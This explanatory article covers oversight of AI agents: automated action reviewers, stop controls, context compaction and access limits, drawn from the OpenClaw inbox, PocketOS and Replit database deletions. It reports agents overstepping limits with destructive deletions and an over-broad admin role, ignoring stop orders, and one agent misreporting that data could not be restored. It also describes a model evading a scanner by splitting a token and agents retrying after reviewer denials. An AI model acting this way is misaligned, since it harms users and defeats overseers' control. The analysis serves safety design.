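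Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a different problem. Among the sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. The gap held at every level of severity.

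Even if users hadn't chosen their own mode, the flagging could produce the gap by itself. For example, if each mode led to six seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode ones, perhaps because unattended runs more often look suspicious, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how many there were in total, so the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

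In one case, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A tired user could easily have approved it, since they had asked Claude to set up access.

### Checks when work passes to a subagent

Subagents are a problem for a reviewer that judges actions by what the user said. Inside a subagent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent asks for looks fully authorised.

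Auto mode therefore checks delegated work at three points. Before the subagent starts, the reviewer examines the task description and can block the task. At this stage, it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same process as the first agent's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its actions and its report, because something the subagent read could have hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem, the first agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. This final check can keep a bad result from spreading, but it can't undo what the subagent has done.

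These checks are better than trusting the first agent's version of the request. They probably wouldn't help with limits that several subagents share, such as the €900 budget for the Lisbon trip, because each instruction looks acceptable by itself and the reviewer would need to add up the costs to see the problem.

### OpenAI's Auto-review and Cursor's version

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and has to request approval for actions outside it, such as contacting a website or editing files elsewhere. Auto-review sends most of those requests to a separate agent instead of to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

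Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. With manual approval, the user would have been asked about each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

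Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeagerness and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms, because people approve nearly everything and the reviewer may sometimes have been right to disagree. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, and that it offers no protection against harmful actions inside the sandbox, because those actions are never sent to it.

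OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its private reasoning, and can look things up. With this information, it could tell where the name of job abc123 came from, but it also reads more text that strangers may have written. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did better without the agent's messages and tool results. Those tests used Anthropic's own reviewer and cases, so the best choice may differ for another model.

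Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a smaller and faster reviewer at Cursor. It can open project files, because whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, along with artificial cases of serious harm. It also ran the same case several times, and the engineers took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear. Gomes and McPeak report how often the reviewer blocks actions but not how many dangerous ones it misses, so their figures describe convenience better than safety.

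| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most that aren't reads or edits in the project folder | Most that need approval to leave the sandbox | Those that no allowlist or sandbox covers |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, tool calls, standing instructions | User's and agent's messages, tool calls and results | The action in context, plus project files it opens |
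| How often it blocks | 0.4% of harmless calls | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Published catch rate | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of artificial cases | None |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then it asks the user | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, then it stops the agent's turn | Not stated |

The rows don't allow a ranking, because each company tested its own product on its own cases and counted different things.

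A block also works only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after Auto-review had denied a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra did not try in any run.

### When permission is unclear

OpenAI has since adapted Auto-review for dots and tested it on six kinds of problem, with 30 artificial cases of each. It made these cases by editing records of employees' dots at work so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the part of a message in which the user had permitted it. This is a good way to test for consent because it changes the permission without changing the action.

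The reviewer generally did well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. With 30 cases per category, one case changes the result by more than three percentage points, so a small gap could be chance. But Anthropic found the same weakness in a different reviewer, using real cases. Both companies' models seem better at recognising a dangerous action than at judging whether the user authorised it.

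Agents have similar trouble keeping track of permissions over time. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last task. It often changed what a dot was allowed to do without telling it directly, so the dot had to work this out from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe breaches, but dots committed less serious ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten.

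When something changed midway through a single task, dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. Users of a long-running agent should therefore tell it when a permission ends, even if that seems obvious from context.

### From option to default

At first, users had to switch auto mode on. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

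Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Scripts that run with no user present also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action in them that would have needed approval.

In October the change spread beyond programming. Anthropic's release notes (2026) list auto mode as on by default in the Claude Science app as of 21 October. The next day, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

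### What the user gains and gives up

The best argument for automated review is that it saves the user's attention for the few actions that need it. Hardly anyone would carefully read all 720 requests in OpenAI's example, but automated review leaves the user only three to answer, which most people could manage.

They might not, since fewer prompts brought no visible improvement in Yan's study. But that study only cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, so it can't show what happens when hundreds are cut to a handful.

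A more serious concern is that the user hears only about actions that the reviewer blocked and the agent couldn't replace with something safer. If the reviewer wrongly concludes that the user agreed to something dangerous, the action runs without a question to the user. The user's judgement is most useful in these cases, because the user knows best what "clean up the PR" was supposed to include.

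One improvement would be for the reviewer to ask the user whenever it considers an action dangerous but believes the user has permitted it. Since the reviewer recognised the danger in most of the misses Anthropic examined, this could catch many of them. It would also lead to some needless questions about things the user had requested. Users can already do part of this by writing rules that force a prompt before particular commands, such as every push to a shared repository.

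The main argument against automated review is that it moves a decision from the user to the provider. Vonk chose to switch auto mode on in June and accepted the consequences, but points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. For them, Anthropic has decided how dangerous an action must be before anyone checks it, and which words count as permission.

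Users can adjust some of this. In Claude Code, they can name trusted services, add exceptions and prohibit further actions, but the instructions on how to interpret permission are the same for everyone. Some blocks, such as the one on sending secrets to outsiders, stay in place even if the user explicitly asks for the action. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. OpenAI publishes its review policy and lets users replace it, unless their employer has set one. A Codex user can also approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer can refuse again.

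How much control users lose depends on how much they were exercising before. Someone who approved 97% of prompts by reflex was barely exercising any, and the provider's rules will probably protect them better. Users who read every command give up more, and should keep manual approval for work where a mistake would do serious damage. Both can switch back with a keystroke, though people who have never seen a permission prompt may not know that manual approval exists.

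The October change makes the question harder because nearly all the evidence comes from software work. Anthropic notes that its August data is specifically for Claude Code. Deleting a database is clearly dangerous no matter who asks for it, but whether to send an email depends mostly on what the sender wants. These reviewers are worst at guessing what a user has consented to, and the Lisbon example would require such a guess. A reviewer could see that the message was about to reach sixty people, but it would have to guess whether the user thought of all sixty as "the team".

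Willison drew a different lesson from Anthropic's results. He wants to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on a reviewer's judgement.

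## Stopping an agent already at work: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

Permission prompts and automated reviewers can block an action before an agent takes it. If they let a harmful action through, or the user has neither, the user can still try to stop the agent while it works. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, tried to stop an agent from her phone and couldn't.

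The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that Yue ran on a Mac mini and instructed through a chat app. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) names Peter Steinberger as OpenClaw's developer, though some reports wrongly call it a Meta product. Willison (2026) dates the project's first code to 25 November 2025, so it was about three months old at the time.

### What happened to the inbox

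Yue had tried OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison reproduces her posts and transcribes her screenshot of the conversation.

The agent began moving mail to the trash without asking. It had labelled one command "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. In another label, it wrote that it would keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent by killing every process on it, as she later told it in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like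 She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

In its reply, the agent admitted to having "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", which is its own count, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a trade fair that the agent had deleted the executive's "entire inbox", according to Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. This seems exaggerated, since the "nuclear" command spared recent mail and the keep list. Mail services also usually hold trashed messages for a while before erasing them. Archived messages are safe too, but someone has to separate the wrongly archived ones from those the user archived on purpose.

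Ahmed also reports that Yue called trusting the trial on the toy inbox a "rookie mistake". By her account, the fault appeared only because the real inbox was much larger. If so, the mistake was easy to make, because no number of runs on the toy inbox would have revealed the fault.

### How the instruction got lost

Yue said that her real inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long record with a summary, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The record grows quickly when an agent reads email, because each message it opens is added. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, recent messages stay intact and the full history remains on disk. So Yue's instruction was probably still on the Mac mini, but the model no longer received it. OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save important notes to a file before compaction, which helps only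 if the agent recognises that an instruction like Yue's is important.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction* using gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The agent reviewed a test mailbox under the condition "don't act until I tell you to". Once the record passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that told it to carry on but did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

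That comparison alone doesn't prove that compaction was responsible, because the agent also received the "continue" message only afterwards. The length of the conversation is another possible explanation. *Governance Decay* (2026), a paper on the same problem, cites work in which models follow prohibitions less well as a conversation grows, even when nothing removes the prohibition, and treats this as a separate effect from compaction.

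The sessions point to compaction. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the condition (37%), and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). In both groups the agent was working from a short, freshly compacted record, so the length of the conversation can't explain the difference.

Repeating the condition in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason for the remaining deletions is that a summary can change the goal as well as drop the condition. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam email.

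Wang and colleagues then tested other compaction methods on conditions they had inserted into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The methods kept 17% of the conditions on average, but GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. In sessions with a tool-using agent, the methods kept about 90% of conditions when the record was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the record grew.

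Compaction seems especially likely to drop restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, of three rules given to an agent, about one was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped "don't touch X" rules far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to check its progress, but a rule typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. Task scores barely changed with the amount of compaction, so a user who judged the agent by its progress would have had no warning that rules were missing.

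### Instructions and limits in the software

Yue's condition was a sentence in the model's input, and the software doesn't appear to have checked the agent's commands against it. The harness ran a command to trash mail just as it ran a search. It could instead have held every command that trashes mail until Yue approved it, or the agent could have had a login that let it read messages but not delete them. Compaction can't remove either of these limits because neither is part of the conversation.

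An easier remedy is to keep rules outside the conversation and add them back after each compaction. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends this in a catalogue of 30 design decisions, drawn from building one harness and testing ten others. Wang and colleagues had a model pick out the user's conditions and attach them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the conditions. Models tested on what to do next then followed them 93% to 96% of the time.

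After the deletion, OpenClaw apologised to Yue, promised that it wouldn't happen again and saved a rule to its memory. A rule in a file is more likely to survive than a promise in a chat, but the model still might not follow it.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that enforcement matters even for a strong model. When a warning prohibited an action, Astra did not comply in 15% to 17% of runs, depending on how much time it had, but it never got past a block by the automated reviewer. The warning and block tests used different tasks, so enforcement may not explain the whole gap.

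### Why typing "stop" didn't work

A harness can treat "stop" as a command and halt the agent directly, or it can pass the word to the model as ordinary text. In the second case, the model may not receive the message until it finishes what it is doing, and the agent stops only if the model then follows the instruction.

OpenClaw's next changes suggest that this happened to Yue. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of punctuation the software now accepts. OpenClaw's help page also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's messages now work. The notes describe an expanded list, which implies that some shorter phrases already worked in February. If Yue had known one of them, she might have been able to stop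 the agent from her phone.

The stop phrase works only if it is the whole message. "Stop, those are my tax receipts" would presumably still go to the model as text, and people in a panic tend to explain themselves. The rule prevents a request like "stop the newsletters from coming" from halting the agent. A stop button would avoid both missed and accidental stops.

### What a stop has to reach

Even a stop that the software recognises may halt only part of the work. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, a 2026 paper, tests agents that receive a halt order partway through a server check. It sensibly counts an agent as stopped only if the agent issues no further commands. But commands the agent has already issued may still be running, and other agents may still be acting for it.

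| Where work may continue | Example | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current turn | The model is choosing a hotel | The harness cancels its request to the model |
| Tool calls, running or queued | The browser is submitting a booking form | The harness ends the running program and clears the queue |
| Subagents | A second agent is buying the flight | The harness passes the stop to every subagent |
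| Scheduled jobs | A daily search rebooks if the fare drops | The user or the harness deletes the schedule |
| Other services | The airline has issued the ticket | Nothing the harness does; the user has to ask the airline |

A screen can also show that an agent has stopped when it hasn't. Joshi describes a case in which the harness displayed "aborted" while the command kept running. Joshi says a stop should also cover automatic retries and open approval requests. Otherwise, a user who has stopped the agent could still trigger the action by clicking an old "approve" button. Joshi's own harness passed the basic test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but failed the full checklist item.

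Stopping subagents may require a separate command. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* documentation describes `/stop` as aborting the current run, and a copy of the command list includes a separate `/kill` for one or all subagents. A user whose agent is deleting their email shouldn't have to work out whether `/stop` also stops its subagents.

Closing the program may only postpone a scheduled job. In February, Willison noted that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, skipped scheduled tasks while its app was closed and ran them automatically once the user reopened it. This is convenient for tasks like a weekly report, but alarming if the user was trying to prevent the job from running.

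Once the work has passed to another company's software, the harness can usually only request that it stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in common agent frameworks and standards. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, software that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a standard for communication between agents, attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success. Microsoft's AutoGen cancels some tools and lets others finish. CrewAI, another framework, has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of rounds.

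Killing every process on the Mac mini was crude, but it stopped everything running there at once, including any local subagents. Yue could do this because the machine was Yue's own and within reach. A dot runs in the cloud, so its user can't get to the machine and depends on OpenAI's stop control.

Users of either kind of agent may also be able to cut off its access at the service it is using. *The Law of Stop*, a legal study by Perez (2026), calls withdrawing a system's identity and permissions a hard stop. If Yue had been able to revoke OpenClaw's access to her mail account from her phone, the agent could have kept issuing commands, but the mail service would have refused them. Revoking access also blocks subagents and scheduled jobs that use the same login, but it does not restore messages already in the trash.

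Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. When someone could in principle have stopped an agent but didn't, the usual reason was that they lacked an adequate technical means of doing so. For harms such as deepfakes and fraud, the reason was more often that nobody had clear authority to act. These proportions are rough because the models relied on incident reports, which often lack detail.

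### When stopping leaves things worse

Yue was right to stop the agent as fast as she could, because every further command trashed more mail. In other tasks, stopping between steps can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving the Lisbon traveller to an earlier flight, and the user stops it after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. The traveller now has no ticket, which is worse than having either one. If the user stops an agent after it has paid but before it has recorded the payment, it may pay again when restarted.

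Chemical plants have the same difficulty. Perez points out that an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in a set order. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state", but it doesn't define a safe state. An email assistant probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but the same question applies to it. An agent halfway through a rebooking, for example, might need to complete one more step to reach a safe state.

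The alternative is to reverse what the agent has done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats this as the hardest implementation problem in interrupting agents, because their actions have effects outside the software. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state doesn't cancel a flight it booked, and it can do new damage. According to *Airlock*, replaying a task in CrewAI runs every later task again, so the agent could send the same email twice. One safeguard in Joshi's catalogue is to record each action with outside effects before it runs. After a sudden stop, the user can then at least see which payments and messages may have gone through.

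A well-designed agent would probably need two stop controls. One would halt everything immediately, for cases like Yue's. The other would let the agent finish its current step, then pause and list what it has done and what remains, so the user can decide whether to finish the job or undo it.

### Pausing an agent when nobody is watching

Yue could intervene because she was watching the chat while the agent worked. Users often aren't watching, and even experienced Claude Code users interrupt it in only about 9% of turns.

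OpenAI has tried to make up for this by having a second model watch the whole run. The company had given some employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then suspended access when the model began getting around restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. A reviewer checking one action at a time could have found each step acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor that followed, which looks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue the work.

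When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the monitor and the other new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them specifically to retain instructions kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. A similar monitor might have paused OpenClaw at the first trash command if it had kept Yue's instruction after the agent lost it.

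### Changing the instructions partway through

Users often want to correct a task rather than end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 165 tasks on test versions of five websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. About 60% of the way through each task, a message added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail.

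When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 55% of the tasks, and Mistral Large 3 completed 23%. Opus completed 13% when it never received the requirement, so it was clearly using the new information. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message.

The scores don't show how much of the failure the interruption caused, because some tasks would have been difficult without it. All six models are also at least a year old. More importantly for user control, the messages only supplied information. None contained an instruction to stop or revoked a permission.

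OpenAI's tests of dots come closer to that, because some episodes involved revoking a permission partway through a task. There were no failures in the 17 episodes where a permission explicitly changed. This is encouraging, but with so few episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. There were four failures in the other 32 episodes (12.5%), and OpenAI found some ambiguity in what was allowed in each of the four.

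Dots had more trouble with unannounced changes across a series of tasks. Violations rose from 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks (seven in total) to 19.7% with ten (twelve in total). Some increase is expected because more tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, but if every task carried the same risk, the rate would have risen only to about 14%. The larger increase suggests that each task gets riskier as the history behind it grows, perhaps because the dot has more old permissions to confuse with current ones. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it did, so the difference could also be due to chance. Setting an explicit budget for the model's reasoning lowered the rate over twelve tasks but made little difference over seven.

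## Limiting what an agent can reach: the PocketOS database deletion

Summer Yue had about three minutes to type messages to an agent that was trashing her email. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Even a user who is watching can't interrupt an agent that fast. Protection has to come from limits, set before the agent acts, on what it can reach and how permanent its actions are.

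### From a test environment to the live database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on Saturday 25 April, the day after the deletion. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the software where developers test changes before customers get them.

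The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an API token, which works as a password between programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single command, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, the data that customers were using.

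Deleting the volume also deleted PocketOS's backups, and the most recent copy the company could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

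Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. In Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the agent's command had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

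Both companies partly admitted that they could have done better. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion should have been reversible and that Railway's token page hadn't made clear how much access each token gave. Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway, but said PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no reply from either.

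### Where the chain could have broken

The deletion needed five things to go wrong, and at least one company could have prevented each of them.

| Cause | Who could have prevented it | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | Anthropic or Cursor | Better training, or a check on commands before they run | Training lowers the risk without removing it, and checks cause false alarms |
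| Written rules didn't hold the agent back | Cursor or PocketOS | Software that blocks deletion commands | It also blocks deletions the user wants |
| The token could do far more than manage domains | PocketOS | Keep the token where the agent can't read it | A few minutes |
| | Railway | Offer tokens that allow only certain operations | A more complicated permission system |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Railway | Delay every deletion | Two more days of storage |
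| The backups went with the volume | Railway or PocketOS | Keep a copy that the same command can't delete | Storage fees and an occasional test |

The agent's choice is the hardest to explain. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such a reply from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. Although the reply reads like a confession, it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

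In Yue's case, compaction had removed the user's instruction. But the PocketOS agent could still quote one of its rules after deleting the database, so the rule had probably been in its input all along. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. A request to Railway isn't a git command, so the agent broke the rule's intent but not its wording. Crane says the project also had its own explicit safety rules. He concludes that such text is "advisory, not enforcing", which fits both incidents.

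A permission prompt might not have helped much either. The command named the operation, `volumeDelete`, but identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb". A careful user would probably have stopped at the word "delete". But a user who believed, as the agent said it did, that this was a staging volume would have seen no sign of the mistake in the command. An automated reviewer would have had the same problem unless it looked up the volume.

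Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control, but Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. Railway's *Public API* partly supports Abdelwahab, since it describes tokens that work in only one environment of one project. A token for staging alone would have kept the agent away from the live data. But PocketOS needed the token for web domains, which probably belonged to the live service, and the documentation lists no way to restrict such a token to particular operations. Even the narrowest token that could do the job might therefore have been able to delete the production volume. DigitalOcean (2024), another hosting company, made tokens with per-operation limits generally available two years before the incident.

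Railway could have fixed the deletion command more easily than anyone else, and an earlier customer's loss had warned it of the problem. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours. Deletion through the API, the interface that other programs use, was immediate. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer used the API to delete one of two volumes and picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the documentation stated (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API within four days of the PocketOS incident, which suggests that the change was fairly easy.

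The employee who answered in April also didn't mention the disaster backups, which Railway says it keeps for everyone. Crane got his data back after publishing a post that eventually drew more than 6.8 million views. Backups are much less useful in an emergency if customers don't know about them and can't restore them themselves.

Losing the ordinary backups was also a documented risk. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane hadn't known this, according to Information Age. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, but a company with essential data should still keep a copy with a different provider, under a login that its agents don't have.

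Some of Railway's other customers held PocketOS responsible. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a discussion started by sungkhum, one wrote that anyone who doesn't leave such a key "in a random file" should be fine. This is sound advice, but following it requires users to remember every key on every machine. The delay required one company to change a single command, and it also protects people who make the mistake themselves.

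### Giving an agent less access

The remedy is usually called the principle of least privilege, which security engineers have taught since the 1970s. Each program should have only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that only needs to read a database gets a login that can't write to it, and an agent that manages domains gets a token that can't access storage.

Applying the principle to agents is harder than it sounds, because an agent's reach includes every credential it can find. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but according to Crane and Abdelwahab, nobody gave the agent the token for this job, and it found the token on disk. Ordinary programs use the credentials their programmer specified, while an agent that can search files and write its own commands may use any it comes across. Limiting the login a user gives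 the agent therefore does little if the agent can find a more powerful one.

Access limits protect users who aren't watching. The permission prompts and reviewers described in earlier sections help only as often as they catch a bad action. An access limit doesn't make mistakes less likely, but it caps the damage they can do. If an agent's login can't delete email, the agent can't delete email by mistake, even when the user is tired or absent.

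Credentials can also be limited in time, so that a token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in a file a month later. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the connection provides a fixed set of tools. The PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes by writing its own request, and an agent with a command line could do so again if it found an old token that still worked. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

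Long-lived credentials are a risk even without an agent. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) describes an October 2026 breach at Railway in which an intruder may have obtained customers' stored passwords and keys. Railway invalidated all API and project tokens created before the breach. Customers also had to replace credentials for other services, and some of these credentials can't be given narrower permissions. For example, a login for Prisma Postgres, a database service, always lets its holder read and change the whole database.

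Token expiry does little to stop an agent that already holds a valid token, because even a very short-lived token lasts much longer than the nine seconds the deletion took.

### Sandboxes

An agent's sandbox can be a restricted area on the user's computer, as in Codex, or a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced virtual machines for agents in September, with Claude Code and Codex already installed. The user can save a copy of the prepared files, let agents try several approaches in parallel and destroy the machine afterwards.

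In the PocketOS case, a sandbox would have helped if it had left out the file with the token or blocked connections to Railway's API. A sandbox with both the token and open internet access would have made no difference, because the damage happened on Railway's servers. Railway's own sandboxes can connect to a project's private network so that an agent can work with existing databases. This makes them more useful, but isolating the agent's files doesn't protect a live database that the agent can change.

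Sandboxes also make mistakes easier to reverse. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, points out that an agent soon changes much more than database tables, such as by downloading code and installing programs. Restoring the database alone would leave those changes in place. The group released two open-source systems, StateFork and Waypoint (unrelated to the plan-review tool of the same name), which save and restore the whole working environment. An agent can then try a risky repair on a copy, and the user can discard the copy if the repair fails. Restoring the environment can't undo actions that reach beyond it, such as sending a payment or an email.

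### Delayed deletion and undo

Railway's delay is an example of soft deletion, in which a service marks data for removal but keeps it for a set time so the user can restore it. When Railway queues a deletion, it emails the user a link for restoring the volume, so the user learns of the deletion even if they weren't watching the agent.

Crane instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. He also suggested making the caller type the volume's name, but an agent could do that as easily as a person. A text message would work, but it would also stop every automated script that legitimately deletes old volumes at night. Delaying deletion lets those scripts run and still gives a person time to object, so it is the better default for most deletions. Confirmation is better for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending customer data to a stranger.

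The length of the delay matters too. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes because his product broke. But if an agent deletes something that nobody uses until Monday, and nobody reads email over the weekend, the data will be gone before anyone notices.

Delaying deletion can also cause problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user who had deleted an OpenClaw installation couldn't install a new one because the old volume still counted against their storage limit. Railway offered no way to force the deletion. This restriction is irritating, but it makes the delay effective, since an agent could use any override available through a user's token. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another user, meirelon, saw that a volume was still listed, assumed the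 deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake and might then look for a more drastic method.

A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that empties a table or overwrites its records. Undoing that damage requires point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to its state at a chosen moment. Railway began testing this for MySQL, a common type of database, in September.

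### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

Before the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent had already deleted another company's live database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but he was able to restore it, which is a good reason to ask the service, rather than the agent, what can be recovered.

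The deletion happened mainly because Lemkin's test version and live app shared one database, which he hadn't realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to separate the two. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database but can read a regularly updated, read-only copy. This follows the principle of least privilege and makes the agent only slightly less useful, because it can still investigate problems with live data. When the user publishes the app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database are applied to the live one, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. Replit's checkpoints also restore code and database contents together.

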